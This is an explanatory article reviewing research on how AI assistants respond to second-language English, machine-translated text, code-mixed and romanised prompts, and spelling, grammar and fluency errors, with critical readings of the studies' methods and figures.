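# How AI assistants handle non-native, machine-translated and mixed-language prompts

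## Prompts in second-language English, translated text and mixed languages

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept prompts in dozens of languages, and many people write to them in a language other than the one they grew up with. Some use English they learned at school. Some write in their first language and use a translation tool to turn the message into English before the assistant reads it. Others mix two languages in one message. The choice can affect the answer's accuracy and language, and whether the assistant answers at all.

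A second language is one that a person learned later than their first, and "non-native" writing is writing in a second language. The label doesn't indicate fluency, which is how proficient a text is in spelling, grammar, vocabulary, organisation and the development of ideas. Plenty of non-native writing is highly fluent, more so than a lot of first-language writing.

### One request in four forms

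Suppose a Spanish speaker in Britain has moved out of a flat and wants the deposit back. The request might reach an assistant in any of these forms (all four are made-up examples):

- Fluent English: "I moved out two months ago and my landlord still hasn't returned my deposit. Can you help me write him a polite but firm email?"
- Learner English: "I left the flat and I am waiting since two months that the owner gives me back the money of guarantee. Can you help me to write him an email polite but firm?"
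- Machine-translated English: "I left the apartment two months ago and the landlord still has not returned my bail. Can you help me write him an educated but firm email?"
- Spanish and English mixed: "Dejé el piso hace dos meses y el landlord todavía no me ha devuelto el deposit. Can you help me write him a polite but firm email?"

The learner's version has the most visible faults, but a patient reader can recover its full meaning. "Money of guarantee" is odd enough to make the reader stop and work out what it must mean. The machine-translated version reads more smoothly but is more dangerous, because its mistakes are harder to notice. The Spanish word *fianza* can mean either a rental deposit or bail, and *educado* means "polite" but can be mistranslated as "educated". A good translation system would probably choose the right senses if the sentence mentioned a landlord, but a shorter message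 provides less context. When the system chooses wrongly, the English is still grammatical, and the assistant never sees the Spanish that would reveal the mistake.

The mixed version contains no mistakes. A reader who knows only one of the languages would miss half of it, but a bilingual reader would hardly notice the change.

### Where second-language features come from

Most of the learner's phrasing puts English words into Spanish patterns. Spanish puts many adjectives after the noun, uses a present tense for waiting that began in the past, and follows "wait" with a clause that begins with "that". Linguists call carrying these patterns into another language "transfer". "Money of guarantee" also follows a Spanish pattern, noun plus *de* plus noun, but the learner built this description because they did not know the word "deposit".

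Some features of learners' English have little to do with their first language. *On the Similarities Between Native, Non-native and Translated Texts* (Rabinovich, Nisioi and colleagues, 2016) reviews older research in which Chinese and Spanish speakers went through similar stages in learning English negation and questions. Learners also apply rules where they do not hold, as in "informations" or "he goed". They avoid constructions too. A writer who is unsure of "hasn't returned" can write a plainer or longer sentence that contains no error. Counting errors will therefore understate how far a learner's text differs from a first-language writer's.

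### What learner text and translated text share

Rabinovich and colleagues compared three kinds of English from the European Parliament: speeches by members from England, speeches in English by members from outside the UK and Ireland, and English translations of speeches in other languages. Subject and style are much the same across the three because they share a setting. The non-native speakers were advanced, since members may speak any official EU language and these members chose English.

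Rabinovich and colleagues removed the punctuation from native, non-native and translated texts, cut the texts into chunks of about 2,000 words and trained a classifier to tell the three varieties apart. Using only function words (such as "the", "of" and "which"), the classifier sorted 96.6% of the chunks correctly. But when the researchers set a clustering program to find only two groups, it put the non-native and translated texts together and the native texts on their own.

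Non-native and translated English both use a smaller range of words than native text, with fewer pronouns and fewer idioms. "Red tape", "figure out" and "in light of" appeared dozens of times in the native speeches and never in equal amounts of the other two. Both also use more explicit connectives: "moreover" was about four times as frequent as in native speech, and "to conclude" almost six times. All of this is correct English that a grammar checker would pass, so correcting a learner's errors does not turn the prompt into what a native writer would have written.

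Non-native and translated English also differ from each other. Non-native speakers preferred "maybe" where translators wrote "perhaps", and their sentences averaged 26 words, compared with 30 for translators. On most measures, translated text fell between native and non-native text, which makes sense because the translators were native English speakers.

Traces of the original language survived in both the translations and the non-native English. The team built statistical models of the grammatical patterns in translations from Romance languages (such as Spanish and French) and from Germanic ones (such as Dutch and Swedish), then tested how well each model predicted the English of non-native speakers. They compared the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The Romance model was clearly better for Romance speakers, at 8.43 against 8.64. The Germanic model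 was only slightly better for Germanic speakers, at 8.77 against 8.79, and speakers from Germany did not fit the pattern.

These results apply only partly to AI prompts. The translators were people, so the study doesn't show how machine-translated text behaves, and a professional would not write "bail" for "deposit". The classifier also needed 2,000 words, so its results are little evidence of what anyone could detect in a two-line request. The overlap between translated and non-native writing still matters for research on assistants, because some researchers use translation to imitate learners. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a language model translate Chinese prompts into English at set levels of fluency. Rabinovich and colleagues' findings give some reason to think such text resembles non-native writing, but also good reason not to treat the two as the same.

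### Kinds of mixing

Code-switching, or code-mixing, is the use of two or more languages in one sentence, message or conversation. Some linguists use "code-mixing" only for mixing within a sentence, but many use the two terms interchangeably.

When a sentence mixes two languages, one usually provides the grammar, including word order, and the other contributes words. *Code Mixologist* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026), a guide for people who build language models, gives the standard terms for these, the matrix language and the embedded language. In "el landlord todavía no me ha devuelto el deposit", Spanish is the matrix language because it provides the articles, the verb and the word order, while English contributes two nouns. Counting words would not always identify the matrix language, since a sentence can have Spanish grammar and mostly English nouns.

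The tenant's message then changes language at a full stop, and each sentence follows the grammar of its own language. People also switch between turns of a conversation, asking one question in Spanish and the next in English. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) observed 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba chatting with a bot. Switching between turns was the usual pattern, and mixing languages within a message was rare.

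A prompt can also contain two languages without mixing them, with the request in one and the material in the other. The tenant might paste in an English tenancy agreement and ask in Spanish what the clause on deposits means. The assistant has to recognise which text is the request and which is the material to work on.

Romanised text is written in Latin letters although its language normally uses another script. It need not involve a second language. It is common in India. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages that mothers and caregivers had sent to a maternal health organisation. Over 80% of the Hindi messages, 73% of the Telugu ones and about 40% of the Marathi ones were in Latin letters. Romanised spelling has no fixed standard. One Hindi message, asking what to do and not do in the eighth month of pregnancy, reads "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye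 ky ni krna chaiye". It appears to spell *kya* as both "kya" and "ky", and it also mixes in the English word "month".

Research on bilingual speech mostly links mixing languages to skill in both rather than an inability to manage in either. Beatty-Martínez, Navarro-Torres and Dussias (2020) report in *Codeswitching* that highly proficient bilinguals tend to favour complex switches within a sentence, while less proficient speakers keep to detachable phrases such as "you know". Not every bilingual switches, and those who do follow the habits of their community. Even then, most of their utterances are in a single language, as were 94.2% of some 42,000 utterances in a collection of Spanish–English conversations from Miami.

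Bilinguals follow rules when they mix languages, and they notice when someone breaks them. *Code Mixologist* describes a long-standing proposal that speakers switch where the word orders of the two languages line up. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) reports an experiment in which people enjoyed a shared map task less, and did worse at it, when a Spanish–English chatbot switched at random or produced phrases such as "la fork" ("la" is feminine, but the Spanish word for fork is masculine).

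Gaps in vocabulary do cause some switching. *Development of intrasentential code-switching patterns in Spanish-speaking English learners* notes that children are more likely to switch when they lack an equivalent word, and that they should do so less as they learn more. But a switch alone doesn't show why the writer switched. Our tenant may have written "deposit" because he couldn't think of the Spanish word, or because every letter from the landlord used it.

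### What the model receives, and why people choose English

Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed list. Developers build the list by counting which sequences of characters occur most often in a large sample of text, usually mostly English. The tokenizer therefore tends to keep a common English word as one token, but more often splits misspellings, romanised words and words from other languages into several.

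Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted the tokens that tokenizers in current use need for the same news text in different languages. French needed 1.31 to 1.58 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer, and Hindi 1.34 to 4.56 times as many. The mix of languages in a tokenizer's training text can make a large difference. When Serval built small experimental tokenizers without any French in their training text, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. Making a quarter of the training text French cut that to 1.17. The experiment does not explain the figures for commercial tokenizers, which have to cover many languages and computer code and whose training data are not public.

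Extra tokens raise the price of a request and use up the limited amount of text a model can handle at once. Serval did not test whether the model also understands less, and the extra tokens alone are not evidence that it does. Understanding depends more on the model's own training, which English also dominates. Because a model has seen far more requests and answers in English than in Hindi, it is reasonable to expect better answers in English.

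In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 95% of chatbot users wrote in Italian and 52% also used English. Graduates were more likely to use English than non-graduates (56.5% against 38.2%). Many users kept English for work and Italian for personal matters, and some thought English prompts gave more reliable results. Smaller groups used English because of the technical information available in it, or to practise the language.

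The largest data set on this comes from Microsoft's Copilot. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined 686,722 conversations by 54,841 repeat users between April and September 2024. In Africa, Asia and Oceania, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the estimated share of people who know English. In Europe and the Americas it was generally smaller. Languages in which models scored poorly on an exam-style benchmark hardly appeared at all. This could be because weak performance pushes people towards English, but people who adopt a chatbot early are also more likely to know English. Models have also improved in many languages since 2024.

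There is no reliable figure for how many prompts are written in the user's second language. The Copilot study used software to identify the language of each conversation, but such software labels an English prompt as English whether or not the writer is a native speaker. The data still suggest that the number is large, especially outside Europe and the Americas.

### Three ways an answer can go wrong

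*Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 327 studies, concludes that most language models still struggle with mixed-language input. "Struggle" can refer to quite different problems, each of which needs a different remedy.

The model may misread the request, taking "bail" literally and explaining how criminal courts return money to defendants. Or it may read the request correctly but write a vaguer email than the fluent tenant would have got. Or it may infer, from the phrasing or from something the tenant mentions, that the tenant is a foreigner with little schooling, and leave out legal details it would have given someone else. A clarifying question could fix the misreading, but it wouldn't restore the missing legal details.

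Khullar and colleagues tried to separate misreading from poor answering in a triage task, where models sorted health messages by urgency. They had a second model read Qwen3-32B's written reasoning for its errors on romanised messages and judge whether it had understood each message. In Hindi, 73% of the errors came after adequate understanding, while 74% of the errors in Telugu and 81% in Kannada came from failing to understand the message. These shares are rough, because written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer. A further comparison also suggests that romanised text can lead to worse answers even when the model understands it. Khullar and colleagues wrote identical medical questions in native script and Latin letters and kept only the pairs where the model seemed to have understood both. The romanised versions still scored about four points lower out of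 100.

Zhou and colleagues found that 34 open-weight models (models anyone can download) gave lower-quality answers when prompts in learner-style English were less fluent. Part of that drop could come from the models misreading the prompts, because the scoring compared each answer with what the user had originally asked. But prompts with weak organisation and vocabulary also tended to get answers with weaker organisation and vocabulary, which misreading doesn't easily explain.

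*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that every model it tested did worse for users with lower English proficiency or less education, and worst for users with both. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

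## How spelling and grammar errors affect answers

A prompt with a few spelling mistakes usually gets a sensible answer, even though a single misplaced letter can change the tokens the model receives.

### How a model recovers a misspelled word

Suppose someone writes, "I've had a fever since Monday. Should I see a doctro?" The tokenizer's list includes "doctor" as a single token but doesn't include "doctro", so the typo reaches the model in shorter pieces. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared several tokenizers on this typo. GPT-4o's splits it into "doct" and "ro", and Llama 3.2's into "do", "ct" and "ro".

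The model then converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents it. In training, the model learned a vector for "doctor" that reflects how people use the word, but the misspelled prompt doesn't contain that token. The model instead uses the vectors for "doct", which could also begin "doctrine", and "ro", which appears in many unrelated words.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) traced how a model puts a divided word back together. In the early layers, the last piece takes in information from the pieces before it, so the vector for "ro" starts to reflect "doct" as well. The model then adds what it has learned about the whole word, and the vector at "ro" becomes similar to the one for "doctor".

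Models often fail to rebuild a word from its pieces when letters are wrong. Kaplan and colleagues swapped, deleted or inserted a letter in ordinary words and checked whether the vector at the last piece was closest to that of the correct word. In Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, the vector matched for about 40% of the words at the best layer, and for 66% in at least one layer. When they cut words into pieces without changing any letters, the figures were over 80% and 93%, so unfamiliar pieces are a smaller problem than wrong letters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models can rebuild words even from single characters, and that their later reasoning depends on the rebuilt words.

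The rest of the message also helps. After "fever" and "should I see a", "doctor" is far more likely than "doctrine". Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, concluded that the middle layers do most of this work with wider context. They gave models dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They used only definitions that each model had answered correctly, then added one stray character to the most important word. Gemma 2 still got 86% right in its 2-billion-parameter version and 95% in its 27-billion-parameter version. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

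Tsuji and colleagues also switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most strongly to typos. The smallest model got worse at the misspelled definitions, and its score on the correctly spelled ones also fell, from 100% to 84%. The model seems to handle typos with the same mechanisms it uses for ordinary language rather than a separate spellchecker.

A model may not need to repair a misspelled word where it occurs. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studied five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The early layers made repairs at the damaged words, while later layers gathered the effects at undamaged words and finally at the point where the model produces its answer. Llama 2 may therefore have understood more of the misspelled words than the 40% figure suggests.

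Some misspellings produce another real word. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, and 6 of the 14 small models they tested no longer answered correctly. "Weak" has its own token and vector, so the models had no word fragments to reassemble and had to infer from context that "week" was meant.

Grammar errors do less damage than spelling errors, perhaps because they usually leave English words whole. Altıntaş and colleagues trained their 14 models identically except for the tokenizer. On easy English questions, the models lost an average of 14% of their correct answers to spelling errors and 4% to grammar errors. In Turkish, where one wrong letter in a suffix can change how the tokenizer divides the whole word, they lost 22% and 13%. The test had only 40 base questions and the models were small, so these figures are better evidence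 of which effects are larger than of how large they are.

### Errors in the instruction

Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, added errors to the instructions in translation prompts, but not to the language names or the text to be translated. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model to translate 500 segments of text for each of three language pairs: Czech–Ukrainian, German–English and English–Chinese.

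The researchers took four instructions that other teams had used in a translation competition and created faulty versions of them according to seven error profiles.

The second-language profile combines learners' phrasing with spelling errors. A language model rewrote each instruction as a beginner or an intermediate learner might phrase it, for example "Make this text in Chinese from English", and the researchers removed or edited implausible versions. A program then added spelling errors from a published catalogue of mistakes by native and non-native writers, such as dropping one of two consonants, confusing "s" with "z" or swapping "ie" and "ei". The catalogue's author had found that second-language writers make more spelling errors than native writers, but that the types of error occur in similar proportions. The program could therefore use the same mix of errors for both groups and vary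 only the number.

For each profile, Schmidtová and colleagues calculated the correlation between translation quality and the faulty instruction's similarity to the clean one:

| Error profile | What changes in the instruction | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random typos | Letters change without any human pattern | 0.77 |
| Phonetic | Words appear as a learner might hear them ("Translejt de follouing lajn") | 0.75 |
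| Lazy user | Informal phrasing plus spelling errors | 0.65 |
| Realistic spelling | Common spelling errors and some typos | 0.49 |
| Second language | Learner phrasing plus spelling errors | 0.44 |
| Register | Informal or clipped phrasing | 0.44 |
| Phrasal | Learner phrasing alone | 0.18 |

A correlation measures how steadily quality falls as errors increase, not how far it falls. Suppose four increasingly faulty prompts score 80.0, 79.9, 79.8 and 79.7. The correlation is a perfect 1, though no user would notice the difference. If the scores are 80, 60, 75 and 50, the correlation is only about 0.7, but quality falls by 30 points instead of 0.3. The table therefore doesn't show that realistic spelling errors do more harm than the second-language profile, or that random typos do four times as much harm as phrasal errors. Schmidtová and colleagues sometimes treat a higher correlation as a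 stronger effect, which the correlation alone doesn't justify.

The averages also combine very different results for individual instructions. For phrasal errors, the correlations ranged from 0.59 to −0.67. The −0.67 was for the plainest full sentence, "Translate the following text from" one language to another, which tended to work better after the researchers simplified it. A short translation instruction also leaves little room for bad phrasing. The low figure here doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding that less fluent prompts get worse answers, which came from a wider range of requests.

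The choice of instruction affected results more than most of the realistic errors did. A good instruction with a few mistakes could work better than a poor one with none, and the best instruction for one model could be the worst for another. GPT-4o-mini did well with a version divided by "###" headings, while other models tended to copy parts of it into their answers. A developer can test several versions and keep the best, but someone who just wants a letter translated will probably write only one version. If the model handles its format badly, correcting the spelling won't fix that.

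Schmidtová and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that errors in the prompts had mostly made the models worse at following instructions rather than at translating. The models added phrases such as "here is your translation", repeated the source text or answered in the wrong language, but the translation often stayed much the same. Automatic scoring penalises any added text, even when a person can ignore it or find it useful, as with the explanations of word choice that Gemini gave more often as errors increased. GPT-4o-mini added little text, so its lower scores were more likely to reflect worse translations.

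Some models produced valid translations even when random typos had made the instruction unreadable. The prompt still contained the names of two languages and a passage in one of them, which is enough to guess the task. Most requests contain fewer clues. If the tenant who wants a deposit back misspells the key words, there may be no correctly spelled text left to infer them from.

### Typos in the question itself

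Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested that harder case in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* by putting typos in the questions but not the instructions. Their program, MulTypo, imitates typing errors on each language's keyboard layout. It can replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key, add or drop a letter, or swap two letters that a typist would press with different hands. It puts more typos in longer words and leaves numbers intact so that a maths problem keeps its answer. In every language except Arabic, volunteers and paid judges found these typos more natural than random errors.

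Researchers tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families in 12 languages. With about one typo for every ten words, the largest Gemma model they tested lost 3.7% of the score it got without typos, and the smallest lost 9.9%. The largest OLMo model also lost less than the smallest, but the smallest and largest Qwen models each lost 5.7%. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores but didn't make the models more resistant to typos. Putting worked examples in the prompt didn't either.

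Typos lowered accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Accuracy fell relatively little when models judged whether one sentence follows from another, perhaps because they can often do this without interpreting every word. It fell more on school maths problems, where one misinterpreted word can make every later step wrong. With four typos for every ten words, the instruction-tuned Gemma models went from about 48% correct to 33% on these problems.

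Typos generally lowered scores less in English than in languages such as Hindi and Bengali. At the lowest typo rate, Qwen's score fell by 5.6% in English, 10.0% in Hindi and 17.5% in Bengali. A Bengali speaker who writes in Bengali to avoid English grammar mistakes may therefore find that each typo harms the answer more. The pattern had exceptions. Gemma's score barely changed in Greek but fell by 11.9% in Russian, a language with plenty of training data.

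The kind of typo matters too, at least when there are many. Zhao and colleagues tested three kinds on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, using seven typos for every ten words. The model solved 38.8% of the maths problems with MulTypo's errors, 16.4% with errors from Wikipedia's editing history and 12.0% with random errors. The Wikipedia collection also includes some substitutions of whole words. Many common typos probably appear in training data, so tests with random typos can exaggerate the problem. The Wikipedia result suggests that MulTypo may understate it.

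### Second-language English and typos together

People who write in a second language also make typos. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (April 2026), Liu, Yang and colleagues tested second-language English and typos, separately and together, on ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. The first two models are much newer than any in the translation study, though models released after the paper may do better.

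The researchers created second-language English with a tool called Trans-EnV. It rewrites standard English with simpler sentences and errors typical of speakers of a particular first language, such as missing articles or verbs that don't agree with their subjects. They chose beginner-level English and eight first languages: Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Mandarin, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They then used MulTypo to add typos at three rates to both the original and the rewritten prompts.

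Three of the six tests had fixed answers: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school maths) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). The other three were open-ended. MT-Bench scores conversations, AlpacaFarm compares each response with a reference answer, and IFEval checks whether a response follows instructions that a program can verify.

These are the percentages of MMLU questions that each model answered correctly, with the second-language results averaged over the eight first languages and typos at the highest rate:

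| Model | Clean English | Second-language English | Typos | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 70.4 | 80.8 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 | 42.2 |

For ChatGPT-5.2, the effects of second-language English and typos nearly add up. Second-language English lowered accuracy by 15.3 points and typos by 4.9, a sum of 20.2, and the two together lowered it by 19.7. (The paper's text gives a gap of 10.8 points between the sum and the combined loss, but its own accuracy figures don't support that.) The combined losses for DeepSeek and Qwen were also within two points of the sum.

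Llama is the exception, with a combined loss of 27 points instead of the expected 40. Liu and colleagues suggest that one kind of error does less additional damage when the other is already present. But Llama's clean score looks odd. It is identical to Qwen's, and the lightest typos lowered it by 10.5 points, while the same typos lowered Llama's score on second-language English by only about one point. A mistake in the clean score would explain most of the gap between the expected and actual combined loss.

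In maths, too, the combined loss was on average close to the sum of the two separate losses, but the open-ended tests showed no consistent pattern. In MT-Bench conversations, ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both lost more than the sum. On IFEval, ChatGPT-5.2 lost less than the sum and DeepSeek lost more. Testing each kind of error separately therefore predicts the combined loss reasonably well on exam questions but poorly in conversation.

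Typos did the most harm on IFEval. ChatGPT-5.2 scored 78.4% with clean prompts, 64.3% with second-language English and 52.9% with heavy typos. DeepSeek's score hardly changed with second-language English but fell 19 points with typos. Errors also hurt instruction-following in the translation study. But part of the loss may come from the scoring. IFEval can require a response to include a particular word, and a model that copies the prompt's misspelling of that word would fail.

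The 15-point loss on MMLU is large for a model as strong as ChatGPT-5.2, but it probably overstates what most second-language writers would experience, because few people with beginner's English write exam questions about law or medicine. Rewriting such a question in simple English could also remove a technical term that the answer depends on, and the experiment relies on Trans-EnV to preserve the meaning. On the fixed-answer tests, scores were highest for French-style English and among the lowest for Arabic- and Spanish-style English. The same program wrote all of it, so the ranking may reflect the program's rules for each language more than how real speakers write.

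### Patient messages

Exam scores don't measure what might happen to a person who relies on the answer. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) examined medical advice, where a small change could matter a great deal. The researchers took 61 cancer cases with patient messages and 147 health questions from Reddit, and changed the writing while trying to keep the medical facts the same. They added typos to some versions, put others all in lower case, and had a language model rewrite others in more uncertain or more "colourful", dramatic wording. The typos were partly meant to represent patients with limited English, though the researchers didn't simulate second-language grammar.

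GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered the messages. The smaller Llama model then checked every answer, including its own, for advice to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or use some other clinical resource. A model can give different advice when it answers the same message twice, so the researchers counted only changes beyond that normal variation.

Typos made the advice on these messages less consistent, but not clearly less cautious. They changed the advice about managing at home 7.0 percentage points more often than asking again did. The changes went in both directions, and the share of patients newly told to stay at home rose by only 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from chance. Typos also made the models 1.9 points more likely to drop a recommendation to see a clinician.

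Informal writing had a clearer effect. When messages were all in lower case, the models switched to advising patients to manage at home 5.2 percentage points more often. Colourful wording raised the rate of such switches by 6.5 points, and it raised the rate of wrong advice to manage at home, judged against clinicians' recommendations, by 5.9 points. The colourful messages were also about 17 words longer on average, so the rewriting may have changed more than their tone.

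Gourabathina and colleagues also tested how accurately models diagnosed 1,333 cases, presented either as written descriptions or through simulated conversations. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on the format. Changing the patient's gender, in cases where it should have made no medical difference, lowered accuracy by almost as much. This makes it hard to attribute the drop to misspellings in particular, since the models may have been sensitive to any change in the text.

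## How wording and organisation affect answers

A correctly spelled prompt can still be hard to follow if its ideas come in a confusing order or its words are too general. To measure these problems separately from spelling and grammar, Zhou and colleagues built FABLE, a dataset of 190,911 English versions of real requests for help with writing.

### A five-part scale for fluency

FABLE takes its scale from the ESL Composition Profile, a marking scheme from 1981 for essays by people learning English as a second language (ESL). In Zhou and colleagues' adaptation, a text gets between 1 point (very poor) and 4 points (excellent) on each of five dimensions:

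| Dimension | What it covers | A text at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Relevance and development of ideas | Vague, off the topic or too thin to judge |
| Organization | Order of ideas, coherence, paragraphs | Hard to follow, with little or no structure |
| Vocabulary | Range and choice of words, idioms | Very few words, many of them wrong |
| Language Use | Grammar and sentence construction | So many grammar errors that communication often breaks down |
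| Mechanics | Spelling, punctuation, capitals, formatting | Errors throughout, hard to read |

The researchers took the first message from real chatbot conversations and chose five kinds of task: writing an argument or summary, editing or criticising a text, personal writing such as emails, translation, and fiction. One model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, translated the Chinese messages into good English as a reference. Another, Qwen3-32B, then translated each message up to 14 more times, aiming for a specified level on each dimension. Four of these versions had the same level on every dimension. The other ten mixed levels at random, so a version might combine excellent spelling with poor organisation.

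One message asks for a reply to a foreign friend who wants to tell classmates about Chinese food. The level 1 version begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". In the most fluent version, the friend "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates".

Zhou and colleagues gave the same 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models with 0.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. An LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers, then rated the overall quality of each answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The judge received the reference translation instead of the version the model had answered, so faulty English in that version couldn't directly affect the rating. The score therefore reflects how well the answer served the original request.

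### What one point of fluency is worth

To connect fluency with quality, the researchers used a regression, which estimates how much the quality score changes with one factor while the others stay fixed:

quality = a + b₁ × Content + b₂ × Vocabulary + b₃ × Language Use + b₄ × Mechanics + b₅ × log₁₀(model size) + adjustments

The adjustments cover prompt length, answer length and model family. Organisation is missing because its scores were so closely correlated with the others that the calculation couldn't isolate its effect.

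Answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each extra point on one of the four remaining dimensions. Content and Mechanics had larger effects than Vocabulary and Language Use. A model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher, so the gain from one point on the strongest dimension was about two-thirds as large.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that less fluent users get answers like those of much less capable models. Most users would probably notice less difference than this comparison suggests, because even a tenfold larger model scores only 0.21 points higher, about a fifth of the distance between "average" and "good".

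Small effects on several dimensions can add up. Suppose the tenant's request for a letter scores 2 on all four dimensions, and a friend rewrites it so that it scores 4. The four coefficients range from 0.04 to 0.14 and sum to between 0.26 and 0.46, so raising every dimension by two points gives a predicted gain of 0.52 to 0.92. An answer that would have scored 3.0 would now score between about 3.5 and 3.9. If the friend only corrected the spelling and punctuation, the predicted gain would be at most 0.28.

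These sums are predictions from a formula that compares different prompts, and nobody measured the same request before and after such a rewrite. The formula assumes that going from 1 to 2 helps as much as going from 3 to 4, and that a problem on one dimension doesn't make another one worse. The open-ended tests by Liu, Yang and colleagues showed that a combined effect isn't always the sum of the separate ones. The friend would probably also put the request in a better order, but because the formula leaves out Organization, the other coefficients may already include some of that benefit.

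The results also varied by task. Content and Vocabulary made less difference in editing and personal writing than in other tasks. In fiction, answers to prompts with a richer vocabulary tended to score lower, which differed slightly from the general pattern. For translation requests, scores had little connection with Language Use or Mechanics, possibly because of how the researchers built the dataset. If a Chinese message asks for an English translation of a Chinese passage, translating the whole message into English may leave nothing to translate.

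### Less fluent or less informative?

A low Content score can mean that the writer phrased a request awkwardly or left out something the assistant needs. FABLE's design makes it hard to tell these apart. For level 1, the translating model was instructed to produce ideas that were "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". If that model removed details, the answering model could not recover them, but the judge could still see them in the reference translation and mark the answer down.

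Leaving out details can make answers worse even when the prompt is fluent. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three research agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools, that search for documents and write long reports with citations. They took complete questions and either removed limits such as the time or place, or replaced technical terms with generic words, such as "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers", and checked that the edited questions still read naturally. Both changes made the answers meet the original need less well, and most of the declines were statistically significant. Removing preferences about the form of the answer usually mattered less. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that well-specified prompts outperformed vague ones by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points in maths, medicine and coding.

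Wen and colleagues' result for technical terms suggests that a low Vocabulary score can also mean that information is missing. A learner who doesn't know the word "deposit" may write "the money", and the assistant has to guess whether they mean the deposit or overpaid rent.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether their translations kept the original meaning. People rated 100 of them, and the average was 4.13 on a scale where 5 means that nothing was lost. Versions with a low target level for Content did not lose more meaning than the others, and if anything lost slightly less (the correlation between target level and rating was −0.11). The translating model seems to have kept details of the requests despite its instructions to be vague. For example, the level 1 request about Chinese food has poor grammar, but it still asks for an introduction, one recommended dish with reasons, and about 120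 words.

This answers part of the objection, but the check used the translating model's target levels, whereas the regression appears to use the scores the finished prompts received. A prompt can score low on Content because the original Chinese message was sketchy, however well the model translated it. The regression doesn't compare versions of the same message, so some of the effect of Content may come from differences between the requests. Adjusting for prompt length removes only part of that problem.

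In a second analysis, Zhou and colleagues matched pairs of real Chinese messages with similar meanings, translated the two messages in each pair at different levels of fluency, and compared the answers from three models. Higher scores for Content, Vocabulary and Mechanics still went with better answers. This is stronger evidence that wording matters, although two similar messages can differ in how much detail they contain.

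### Which dimensions matter most

Oddly, Organization made almost no difference in the matched pairs, and Language Use had a negative coefficient, so prompts with better grammar got worse answers when the other scores were equal.

Better grammar probably didn't cause worse answers. This analysis included Organization, which the researchers had dropped from the main one because it correlated too strongly with the other scores. When scores are strongly correlated, a regression can overestimate the effect of one and offset it with a negative estimate for another.

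Errors in the fluency scores could have a similar effect. A model assigned those scores too, and Zhou and colleagues tested it on 656 texts by learners whose level of English was known. The average of its five scores correlated with the learners' levels at only 0.47, and the researchers did not test the dimensions separately. The finding that fluency matters overall is therefore more reliable than any ranking of the dimensions.

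Mechanics, which covers spelling and punctuation, was one of the two strongest predictors of quality across the 34 models, ahead of Vocabulary. The main analysis gave no estimate for Organization. This weakens the paper's conclusion that surface mistakes matter less than vocabulary and the organisation of ideas. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that models rarely copy surface mistakes into their answers.

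The quality scores also have limits. On 100 answers, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.55 with the average of two people's ratings. Random errors by the judge would make the effect of fluency harder to see but wouldn't create a false one. A consistent preference for certain kinds of answer could distort the measured effect. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the 34 models whose answers it scored.

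A program produced all of the less fluent English, as it did the simulated spelling errors in the previous section, and every version came from Chinese. Zhou and colleagues say FABLE isn't meant to reproduce every pattern in non-native writing. They expect some of the findings to hold for other first languages because the five dimensions aren't specific to Chinese. That is plausible, but two prompts with the same scores can contain very different problems. Prompts from real non-native speakers, covered in the next section, are a better test.

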